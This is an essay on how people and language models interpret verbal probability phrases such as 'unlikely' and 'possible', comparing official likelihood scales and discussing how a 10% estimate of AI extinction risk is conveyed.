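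According to Budescu and Wallsten, it is reasonable for speakers to prefer phrases and for listeners to prefer numbers. A speaker's opinion is usually vague, and a phrase conveys that vagueness with little effort. The listener knows that people use phrases differently, and hopes that a number will at least show roughly where the speaker stands. Beyth-Marom suspected that speakers have a less innocent motive, which is that verbal forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

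In the 1990 experiment, one person saw a spinner and used a phrase to describe the chance to a partner, who had to bid for a gamble on it. When both later put numbers on the phrases, the partners' numbers were generally closer to 50% than the speakers'. A speaker who uses a phrase for a 10% chance may therefore leave the listener with a higher figure in mind, even if neither exaggerates on purpose.

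Vagueness can also be useful to a group. Erev, Wallsten and Neal had groups of seven play a game in which one member saw a spinner with three sectors and described the chances to three others, who each bet on a sector. Some groups earned most when everyone chose the same sector, and others earned most when the choices differed. In the second kind of group, speakers used words instead of numbers more and more often. They seem to have noticed that vague descriptions led their listeners to bet differently from one another.

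The psychologist Zimmer defended words on other grounds, arguing in the 1980s that people think about uncertain matters by weighing arguments rather than calculating, so having to give a number makes their judgement worse. In his experiments, people who answered in words seemed to avoid some familiar errors, such as overconfidence. But they typically had only about five answers to choose from, and he did not directly compare them with people answering in numbers.

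Students in the survey of 442 said they would switch from words to numbers if they had solid evidence, or if the occasion was important enough to justify the effort. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and machines express doubt, note that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers, and that doctors' preference is stronger when the consequences are serious.

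This helps to explain why a researcher might say "10%" about AI catastrophe when most speakers would choose a phrase. The evidence is thin, but the subject is very important. A listener who assumes that people give numbers only when they have solid evidence will overestimate how well founded the figure is. The researcher may sincerely hold a credence of about 10%, as the quantity reading requires, and still have chosen to express it as a number mainly because the subject is grave.

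### The same task for language models

Researchers have also given these tasks to language models, and early models did badly. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) offered models a choice between a fitting probability phrase and one that was wrong by at least 40 percentage points. GPT-2, a model from 2019, picked the fitting phrase 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while two researchers did so about 90% of the time.

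Two years later the best models came close to the human averages. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people in the United States to read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". The sentences combined 14 expressions with 60 statements that readers could not check. The participants said how likely the speaker thought each statement was, in steps of 5%, and each saw every expression twice. Ten models then did the same task.

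Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of human answers that matched it exactly. If 30% of the human answers for "likely" were 70%, a model that said 70% would score 30. The average person scored 17.6. Seven of the ten models did significantly better, and the best, Google's Gemini, scored 25.4. Even someone who always gave the most popular answer would score only 27.6, because people disagree so much. More popular answers score higher, and those models gave the most popular answer more consistently than a typical person did, so their higher scores do not show that they understood the phrases better than people do.

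The models did worse when they had information of their own about whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about the boss's pets with 60 true and false statements from a trivia quiz, such as one about the capital of Peru. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the same phrase should have received the same number whether the statement was true or false. But six of the better models gave false statements numbers that were on average 7 percentage points lower than those for true ones. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. In a repeat of the test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers for false statements.

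This bias can affect how a model retells other people's statements. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, in which scientists called something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but it wrote of a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. A reader of the two headlines would not learn that both groups of scientists had expressed the same confidence, though the second headline may be the more responsible one.

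The best evidence on more recent models comes from Petridis and colleagues, who tested 19 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. They asked each model ten times what number each of 11 expressions conveys, without a statement attached, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. On average the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they gave nearly identical answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

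For the other expressions, the models' numbers tended to be higher than the human ones. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% against 37%. If a model uses words as it interprets them, readers will underestimate the risk when it calls a side effect "unlikely". There is only weak evidence that this upward bias is worse for negative words such as "unlikely", although Petridis and colleagues single them out in their abstract. The extra bias for negative words was about 2 percentage points, on the edge of statistical significance, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. Some of the overall gap may come from changes in how people use the words, since the human averages are more than thirty years old.

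Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use probability phrases the same way they interpret them. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number that phrase conveyed. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 percentage points of the original on average. Four models, most of them small, missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. The test cannot show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's confidence with their own, because it contained no statements to believe or disbelieve.

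Duan and colleagues draw a much gloomier conclusion about GPT-4o, an older model. They had it answer science questions and attach phrases to its answers, and then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right. In their table, its "very likely" is worth 36%, compared with 85% for people, and its "likely" is worth 0%. These numbers depend on how accurate the answers were, and GPT-4o might translate the words quite differently. A model that uses "likely" mainly for answers that turn out to be wrong will get a low number for the word, even if it would translate it as a high probability.

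They measured something closer to calibration than to meaning. GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, and when it turned numbers into phrases and back, it missed by only 7 percentage points on average. It can evidently translate probability phrases fairly consistently and still call an answer "very likely" when such answers are usually wrong.

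## Official likelihood scales and where they place ten percent

Kent gave up the idea of printing his chart in the back of every estimate, but American intelligence analysts now have to follow a similar one. The chart is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for analysis across the American intelligence agencies. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of seven phrases, each with its own range of percentages. They can also choose from a second set with the same ranges, in which "highly improbable" replaces "very unlikely". If they mix the sets, they have to tell readers that the terms mean the same thing.

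British analysts have a "probability yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a third scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

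| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
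| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The scales also divide up the range differently. The American bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and no phrase covers a chance of exactly 50%. The IPCC's bands overlap, since "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, including the "very unlikely" range.

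"Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. It is clear enough to anyone who has the yardstick to hand, but British analysts have not always given it the same range. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists an older scale from Defence Intelligence, the military intelligence organisation, on which the phrase meant 25% to 50%, and reports that this scale and the American one differed on every phrase. Defence Intelligence also used "realistic possibility" in its regular Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine, so members of the public have to interpret these phrases too.

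### Likelihood and confidence

All three bodies distinguish how likely an event is from how well supported that judgement is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their sources, the rigour of their analysis and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

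The IPCC's stricter rules let its authors give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. When the processes behind an outcome are poorly known, they must instead describe the evidence and how far experts agree about it. They may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

A 10% chance of extinction from AI would probably fail the IPCC's test, since the evidence is limited and experts disagree widely. Researchers who use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty are combining likelihood and confidence, which these bodies express separately, into one number. "Ten percent, with low confidence" would be more informative, because the speaker would be giving a best estimate and making clear that it could easily change.

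Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member of a writing team write down an estimate before discussion starts. If the Board of National Estimates had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered before publication that they disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

### Whether readers follow the scales

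Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois interpreted the IPCC's phrases. The volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and used a slider to show the probability they thought the IPCC meant. Some saw only the sentences, and others could also open the IPCC's table of phrases. The rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one inside it.

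When the sentences contained no numbers, readers' median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%. Putting numbers beside the words lowered the medians to 24% and 17%, but 41% of answers still fell outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%. Being able to open the table helped only slightly.

The sentences may have made the low phrases harder to interpret. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues had rewritten some "likely" statements as "unlikely" ones, and three of the six sentences with low phrases ended up with a second negative, such as one about heat waves *not* becoming more frequent. A reader who loses track of the negatives will give a high number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same phrase. The scale itself may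 also explain part of the pull towards 50%, because readers have hardly any room to err downwards when the intended answer lies between 0 and 10%.

Budescu and others found the same pull in a much larger study published in 2014, which Budescu (2016) summarises in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 25 samples and 17 languages, and in every sample people took the IPCC's statements to be closer to 50% than intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped in every sample and made speakers of different languages agree more about what a phrase meant, but the remaining disagreement was large. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, report that people's ranges overlapped with the IPCC's by 18.5% on average when people had the table, and by 33.6% when the numbers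 were in the sentence.

The IPCC could change its ranges to match how readers understand the phrases, instead of correcting readers. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from the answers of more than 300 Americans. They plotted how often people gave each number for "very unlikely" and for "unlikely", and put the boundary where the two curves crossed, which made "very unlikely" 0–15%. Among British and Australian readers, roughly 40% to 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones. But "very likely" starts at 65% or 75% on the new scale, depending on the method, so a scientist can no longer use it to distinguish a claim held with 95% certainty from one held with 76% certainty.

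### Tests of the intelligence scale

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on ICD 203. In it, 924 members of the public, just over half of them from Australia, read eight statements from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the phrases. A second could click through to the ICD 203 table, a third could hover over a phrase to see its numerical range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

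Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%. The average overlap was 32% with phrases alone, about 40% with the table or the mouse, and 66% with brackets. Only about half of the people who could open the table did so, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight statements.

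This measure gives people lower scores for being more precise than the scale. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin therefore rescored the answers by the share of each person's range that fell inside the official one. The averages rose to 51% with phrases alone, 60% with the table and 82% with brackets. The order stayed the same, and the table, which most resembles the intelligence agencies' practice, still scored well below brackets.

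People followed ICD 203 more closely than Budescu's volunteers had followed the IPCC's scale, probably partly because of where the boundaries lie. For example, an answer of 17% for "very unlikely" is wrong on the IPCC's scale but correct on ICD 203. The participants were not policymakers, who might learn the ranges by reading such reports regularly. But the NATO officers knew Kent's ranges and didn't follow them, so familiarity may not be enough.

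If an analyst writes "likely (55–80%)", the range in brackets is the scale's definition of "likely", but a reader could take it as the analyst's own range for the event. The analyst's estimate might instead be 75–85%, which overlaps both "likely" and "very likely". Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the words and printing the analyst's own range. They cite an experiment with 1,202 people in which ranges, with or without a phrase, produced better agreement than phrases alone.

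The order of word and number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, who compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first, people tended to associate the statement with outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, much as they did with the word alone. When the number came first, this tendency disappeared. So people may give "unlikely" a fairly high number when asked, but still think of something that doesn't happen when they read the word.

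### The cost of rounding, and the fear of false precision

Agencies keep the phrases despite these results. The UK government says its analysts avoid figures such as 55% because readers might think the judgement more precise than it is, and because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Some practitioners find even seven phrases too many. An essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, criticises debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. According to the essay, analysts rarely consult the ICD 203 scale.

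Intelligence agencies have tried stating probabilities as numbers. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, at a time of general dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House. Wintle and colleagues describe a longer trial in a Canadian unit from 2004 to 2011, where an analyst named Barnes promoted the use of numbers in sentences, such as one that called it "very unlikely (1/10)" that either of two countries would decide to start a war. His colleagues resisted at first because the numbers might look as though they had been calculated. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice and that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

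Whether the extra precision is false depends on whether forecasts get worse when someone rounds them. Suppose an event really has a chance *p* of happening and the forecaster states *q*. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average this comes to

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

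The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating *q* instead of *p*. If the forecaster's finer distinctions are only noise, rounding them away should do no harm on average and may help.

Friedman and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common verbal scales, including the one in ICD 203. Accuracy consistently fell. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of such events can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than ICD 203's seven phrases can convey. These findings weaken the objection that numerical forecasts are falsely precise, at least for questions that tournaments can score. Nobody has shown that the same holds for AI catastrophe, where a forecaster who says 8% one day and 12% another may well hold the same opinion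 on both days.

For rare disasters, the Brier score also understates the harm done by rounding. Under ICD 203, events with chances of 6% and 18% are both "very unlikely", and a reader who goes by the middle of the band will treat both as 12.5%. This adds only about 0.004 and 0.003 to the average error, against unavoidable errors of 0.056 and 0.148. But the second event is three times as likely as the first, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing them. The problem is worse at lower probabilities. If a reader takes a "remote chance" of 0.1% as 2.5%, the middle of the British band, the score worsens by less than 0.001, although the reader has overestimated the danger by a factor of 25.

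### Ten percent on each scale

| Scale | Phrase for a 10% chance | Range of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| ICD 203 | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| UK yardstick | Highly unlikely (at its lower edge) | about 10–20% |
| Older Defence Intelligence scale | None | falls between "highly unlikely" (below 10%) and "unlikely" (15–20%) |
| IPCC | Very unlikely (at its upper edge), and also unlikely | 0–10%, and 0–33% |
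| Ho and colleagues' scale, from readers' answers | Very unlikely | 0–15% |

The scales agree fairly well on how to describe a 10% chance, and the readers in Ho and colleagues' study mostly agree with them. Hubinger stated a chance of *more* than 10%, which is too high for "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but can still be "very unlikely" under ICD 203.

An official using one of these scales could report a researcher's 10% estimate as the view that AI is "very unlikely" to kill everyone. That sounds reassuring even though "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" sounds alarming, mainly because the scale's phrases describe only probability and people also respond to the size of the loss. A 10% chance of rain and a 10% chance of extinction get the same phrase, but the second means more than 800 million expected deaths. Across the ICD 203 band for "very unlikely," expected deaths range from 400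 million to over 1.6 billion.

The bodies that wrote these scales did not intend "very unlikely" as advice to ignore something. ODNI tells analysts to pay particular attention to alternatives when low-probability events could have a high impact, and Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for information about improbable outcomes that would be large or irreversible. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials compiling Britain's national risk register score likelihood from 1 to 5 and plot it against impact on a matrix.

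British planners have also worked with much smaller chances than 10%. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a hazard qualified for the National Risk Assessment if it had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance (0.005%) of happening in the next five years. If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, the chance for the first five years is 1 − √0.9, or about 5%, roughly a thousand times that threshold. Yet both are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, which is too coarse at the low end to make the distinctions that planning for catastrophes needs.

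Some of the alarm comes from how the number is worded. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. A researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% could equally say that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving AI, provided both figures refer to extinction over the same period.

A researcher who said "10%" might object to a headline containing "very unlikely", even though the phrase fits the number. On the threshold reading, the headline omits the researcher's main point. Someone who meant the number purely as a credence could also object, because "very unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening.

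## How severity and wording change what a phrase conveys

People tend to read a higher probability into a phrase when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the *severity effect*. If a doctor tells one patient that she will "possibly" suffer from insomnia and another that she will "possibly" go deaf, the patient warned about deafness will tend to infer a higher probability.

In an early study, *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when it described a worse medical condition. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* says that participants were asked what number a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about conditions including warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. Weber and Hilton suggested that severe events might draw attention to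 higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". Fischer and Jungermann reported a similar result in 1996 for headaches and blindness that were both said to occur "rarely".

Warts and skin cancer also differ in how common they are, and people adjust their interpretation of a phrase to the base rate, or how often such events usually happen. Weber and Hilton found that severity and base rates both mattered, but that neither explained some strong effects of context. To isolate severity, an experimenter needs two medical conditions that are equally common but not equally severe.

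### "Possibly" deaf

Insomnia and deafness met that requirement in France, where each had an incidence of about 4% in 2000. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert used them to test a social explanation of the effect. People often use probability phrases to be polite, as in "you might be misinformed", when they aren't in doubt. In one sample of American speech, 39% of the probability terms served this purpose. A patient may therefore assume that a doctor who says "possibly" about a grave illness is fairly sure of it and breaking the news gently.

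In the experiment, 810 French adults imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. They rated how well every probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10, matched what the doctor thought. Each person's ratings formed a curve for the word, like the curves for "unlikely" described earlier, and the peak was the best-fitting probability. Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful.

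| How people understood "possibly" | Average peak for insomnia | Average peak for deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

Within each of the first two rows, the numbers for insomnia and deafness are close, but far more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness (60%) than about insomnia (17%). If 60% had heard tact about insomnia and the peaks had stayed at 57% and 71%, the average for insomnia would have been 0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 71, or about 65%. So the shift towards hearing tact accounts for most of the rise from 59% to 67%.

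Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the severity effect disappeared. Their peaks averaged 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert take this as strong support for their explanation, but it is weaker than that because people answered the question about tact after giving their numbers. Some who had already given deafness a high probability may have chosen "tactful" to make sense of their own answer. Selecting people who treated the two cases alike on one question will also tend to select people who treated them alike on the other. The researchers had left out another 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness, which made the comparison cleaner but means the averages don't describe everyone who took part.

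The patients' assumption has some basis. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that speakers hedge more when the consequences are serious and when they are talking to someone of higher status. But patients are misled if they hear certainty behind the word when the doctor really is unsure.

### When there is nobody to spare

Harris and Corner (2011) asked people to interpret a forecast that a rise in sea level around an island was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave the phrase a higher number when the rise would make the island disappear than when high cliffs protected it. A difference in base rates can't explain this result, because the event was the same rise in sea level in both cases. Politeness can't easily explain it either, because the forecast wasn't personal bad news.

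Harris and Corner favoured the explanation that the harm from errors is *asymmetric*. If underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, a person who isn't sure of the probability has a reason to err upwards. Suppose a reader thinks "unlikely" could mean anything from 0 to 40%, with every value equally plausible. If the harm grows in proportion to the error and is the same in both directions, the best single estimate is the middle of the range, 20%. If each point of underestimation does three times as much harm as a point of overestimation, the best estimate is 30%, which has three quarters of the range below it. In general, if underestimating does *u* units of harm per point and overestimating does *o*, the best estimate has a fraction *u*/(*u* + *o*) of the plausible values below it. A reader who knew exactly what the phrase meant would have no reason to adjust.

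The adjustment makes sense if the reader has to act on one number and can't say anything else about the stakes. But if someone then multiplies that number by the size of the harm, they count the harm twice, because it has already raised the probability.

Speakers show the effect too. British psychologists and four weather services in Southeast Asia tested it with 213 forecasters and other weather scientists, who placed warnings on a grid with four rows for likelihood and four columns for severity. Each scenario gave the likelihood as a numerical range, such as 70–90%. For the same range, participants on average chose a higher likelihood row when the impacts were severe than when they were minor. If they had wanted to soften bad news, they would have chosen a lower row. They also didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to stress the danger, because the grid had separate columns for severity.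 When they later translated warnings back into numbers, they again gave higher numbers for severe impacts, so they did not correct for their own tendency when reading warnings.

The effect on the chosen rows was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, where the survey was not in the forecasters' first language. The effect may also reflect rarity, since severe impacts happen less often and a 40% chance of one may seem high even to a forecaster who isn't thinking about its consequences. When asked directly, most of the forecasters rejected raising a warning's likelihood because of severity. Only 17% to 32% in each country preferred a grid in which this had been done.

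Politeness and asymmetric losses can both affect how people interpret a phrase, in different settings. The effect of asymmetric losses may depend on whether people can influence the outcome. In experiments that showed people an unambiguous picture of the probability, they judged a very bad outcome more likely than a neutral one if human action could influence it. This might be why asymmetric losses had no detectable effect among the 295 people who took the doctor's words to express only uncertainty. A patient may be able to do little about going deaf, whereas people can act on a storm warning. Nobody has tested that comparison directly, though.

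### Phrases that point towards or away from the event

Two phrases can also convey nearly the same probability but have opposite effects. A phrase's *directionality* is whether it points attention to the event happening ("some possibility") or to its not happening ("quite uncertain"). The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen introduced the idea at a conference in 1987 with an example of two imaginary forecasters, recounted in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (Teigen, 2025). Forecaster A said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and forecaster B said this was not quite certain.

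Two thirds of the people asked thought B had the higher probability in mind, perhaps 70%. Another group was told that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds of them chose A, even though B had done better by any ordinary score for forecasts, having given the event a higher chance. People seem to have given A credit for pointing towards what happened.

In the 1990s Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun devised a test of a phrase's direction in which people finish a sentence that ends in "because". People finish "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…" by writing about rising demand. They finish "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…" by writing about new oil fields. People disagree widely about what probabilities such phrases convey but hardly at all about their direction.

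A phrase's direction affects decisions. In an experiment in Teigen and Brun's *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), people favoured trying a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but not when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, although the two phrases convey about the same probability. People who respond this way need not be confused. A doctor who thinks a treatment is worth trying will tend to say it has some possibility of success, so the choice of phrase is evidence of what the doctor would recommend. A speaker can therefore use such a phrase to make a threshold claim (the chance is high enough to act on) without implying a different probability.

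Direction also affects how people combine probabilities. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is alone, but people sometimes judge the combination of two "likely" events to be more likely than one of them. When the same researchers described events as "uncertain", people correctly judged the combination to be more uncertain. This could matter for any argument with several steps. If three independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51%, and an audience that hears each step called "likely" may miss how much lower the combined probability is.

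Some evidence suggests that direction and quantity are not fully separate. Budescu and two colleagues reported in 2003 that they could predict a phrase's direction from the shape of its curve, so two phrases with the same average may still cover somewhat different probabilities. In a Norwegian study, people seemed to rely mainly on the probability a phrase conveyed and much less on its direction.

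### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

The official scales all describe low probabilities with negative phrases such as "unlikely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test of such phrases, with eight preregistered experiments and 4,150 participants in all. In one experiment, 301 British residents gave a numerical probability for one of four phrases, completed a sentence about a possible flood with a reason for or against it, and picked a rise in sea level that the phrase would describe. A graph showed them the range of projections.

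| Phrase | Average number | Chose a reason against the flood | Picked a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher number than "a small possibility", yet it led most people to think about why the flood would not happen. It also led most of them to pick a sea level rise that none of the projections contained. Someone who reads that AI is "very unlikely" to kill everyone might likewise assume that no serious analysis predicts extinction, even if the writer meant a 10% chance.

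Negative phrases also made scientists seem to disagree with one another. In a second experiment, with 481 people, 48% thought a climate scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with the other scientists in a discussion, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". In conversation, people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who seems too confident, so a researcher who intends a warning may sound like a sceptic if a journalist turns "10%" into "very unlikely".

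The effect of these differences on what people do and how worried they are is less clear. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when there was "a small probability" of one. But in their fifth experiment, with 802 people, the wording of a projection of 3°C of warming made no detectable difference to concern, which averaged 2.64 for "unlikely" and 2.66 for "a small probability" on a scale from 1 to 4. One participant remarked that the negative wording could be alarming because it sounded like a denial of how serious things were. In the sixth experiment, with about 870 people, "unlikely" did lower concern about both warming and winter rainfall. The effect on attention is well established, but the effect on worry depends on something the researchers haven't identified.

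### Numbers have a direction too

A bare percentage also draws attention to the possibility that an event will happen. In the same fifth experiment, some people read that there was a "10–33% probability" of warming reaching 3°C, which is close to the official meaning of "unlikely". Of these, 79% said the statement drew attention to the possibility that it would happen, compared with 75% for "a small probability" and 34% for "unlikely". So an official who replaces "ten percent" with the approved phrase, "unlikely", shifts attention to the possibility that the event won't happen.

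Whether a probability sounds like a reason to expect an event or to doubt it depends on what people expected before they heard it. In a 2010 experiment by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert, people tended to describe a 30% probability as "a chance" if the previous estimate had been 10%, but as "unlikely" if it had been 50%. Kent had worried that calling a 30% chance "improbable" would sound too dismissive. The result suggests that the same 30% can be good grounds for alarm or for relief, depending on the estimate it replaces. A 10% chance of extinction from AI will sound like a possibility to a newspaper reader who had assumed the danger was close to zero, but it may sound unlikely to someone who has just heard Hinton's private estimate of more than 50%.

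Speakers can set the direction with a small word. "There is a 10% risk that the bridge will collapse, because…" naturally continues with a reason such as rusting steel. If the speaker adds "only" before "10%", a reason such as recent repairs fits better. Hubinger's "more than 10%" points upwards. If his credence were 15%, "less than 20%" would be equally true but would sound reassuring. Teigen makes the same point about an audience that can be described as either more than 100 people or fewer than 200.

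"Possible" and "almost impossible" can describe the same event. Teigen told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000, and asked them to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…" About 80% wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 when the sentence began "it is almost impossible to win". Each ticket has a 0.1% chance of the top prize, so both descriptions are fair. Two people who argue over whether human extinction is "possible" or "almost impossible" may agree on its probability.

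The lottery also shows that people use "possible" for the most extreme outcome and reserve "likely" for typical ones. In a study of highway costs, 79% of people said the cost was "likely" to fall in a narrow band in the middle of the forecasts, though the band had only a 16% chance. Few said the same of the highest costs, which together also had a 16% chance. Extinction is at the extreme end of the harms AI might do, so people may resist calling it "likely" for a reason that has little to do with its probability.

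### From deafness to extinction

Most of these experiments used outcomes such as deafness, skin cancer or the loss of an island. The closest evidence on extinction comes from *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997), which compared hazards that could cause a catastrophe with hazards that could not. People rated the same numerical probability as larger when the hazard was potentially catastrophic. This held after allowing for the activity's perceived benefits, and a second study that controlled for base rates gave similar results. The ratings seemed to reflect people's attitude to the hazardous activity as well as the probability. Somebody who already dislikes AI may therefore consider "10%" larger than somebody who likes it does, even if both can repeat the number correctly.

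Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, found that context also changes how certain an expert's numerical forecast seems. They measured certainty on scales without numbers, because people who have just read "70%" will repeat it if asked for a percentage. Part of the effect came from how well the event fitted its setting rather than from beliefs about how common it was. On this evidence, a 10% chance of extinction could seem greater when the scenario feels like a familiar story than when it feels far-fetched.

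These results make it reasonable to expect that people will hear "a 10% chance of extinction" differently from "a 10% chance of rain", but they don't show how large the difference is. In the French experiment, deafness raised the average peak from 59% to 67%. People would hear "10%" as 18% if a severe outcome adds eight points, but as just over 11% if it multiplies the number by 67/59. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and extinction might have a much larger effect than deafness or the same effect.

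Listeners also may not adjust the number upwards. Human extinction has never happened, so a listener who relies on base rates has reason to lower it. Under the politeness account, the adjustment depends on whom the listener thinks the speaker is trying to spare. A listener might suspect that an employee of an AI company is understating the danger to protect the company, and raise the figure as the patients did. A listener who suspects that a campaigner is exaggerating to get attention might lower it.

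The consequences of a wrong estimate can also push people's estimates in either direction. In the experiments, severity raised estimates when people could influence the outcome, and people can influence whether AI causes a catastrophe. For a safety researcher, the worst mistake is to underestimate the danger. An investor or a minister who expects great benefits from AI may be more afraid of giving them up over a false alarm. If each leans away from the mistake they fear most, the researcher will treat a vague "10%" as more than 10% and the investor will treat it as less.

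## "Fifty-fifty" and other numbers used as words

People who answer "50%" in a survey sometimes mean that they are unsure, not that the chance is one in two. By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and suspiciously many had answered 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to the phrase "fifty-fifty". They had people think aloud while answering, and found that many used the phrase to express uncertainty, without a number in mind. The blip vanished when they replaced the blank answer space with a scale showing the possible answers.

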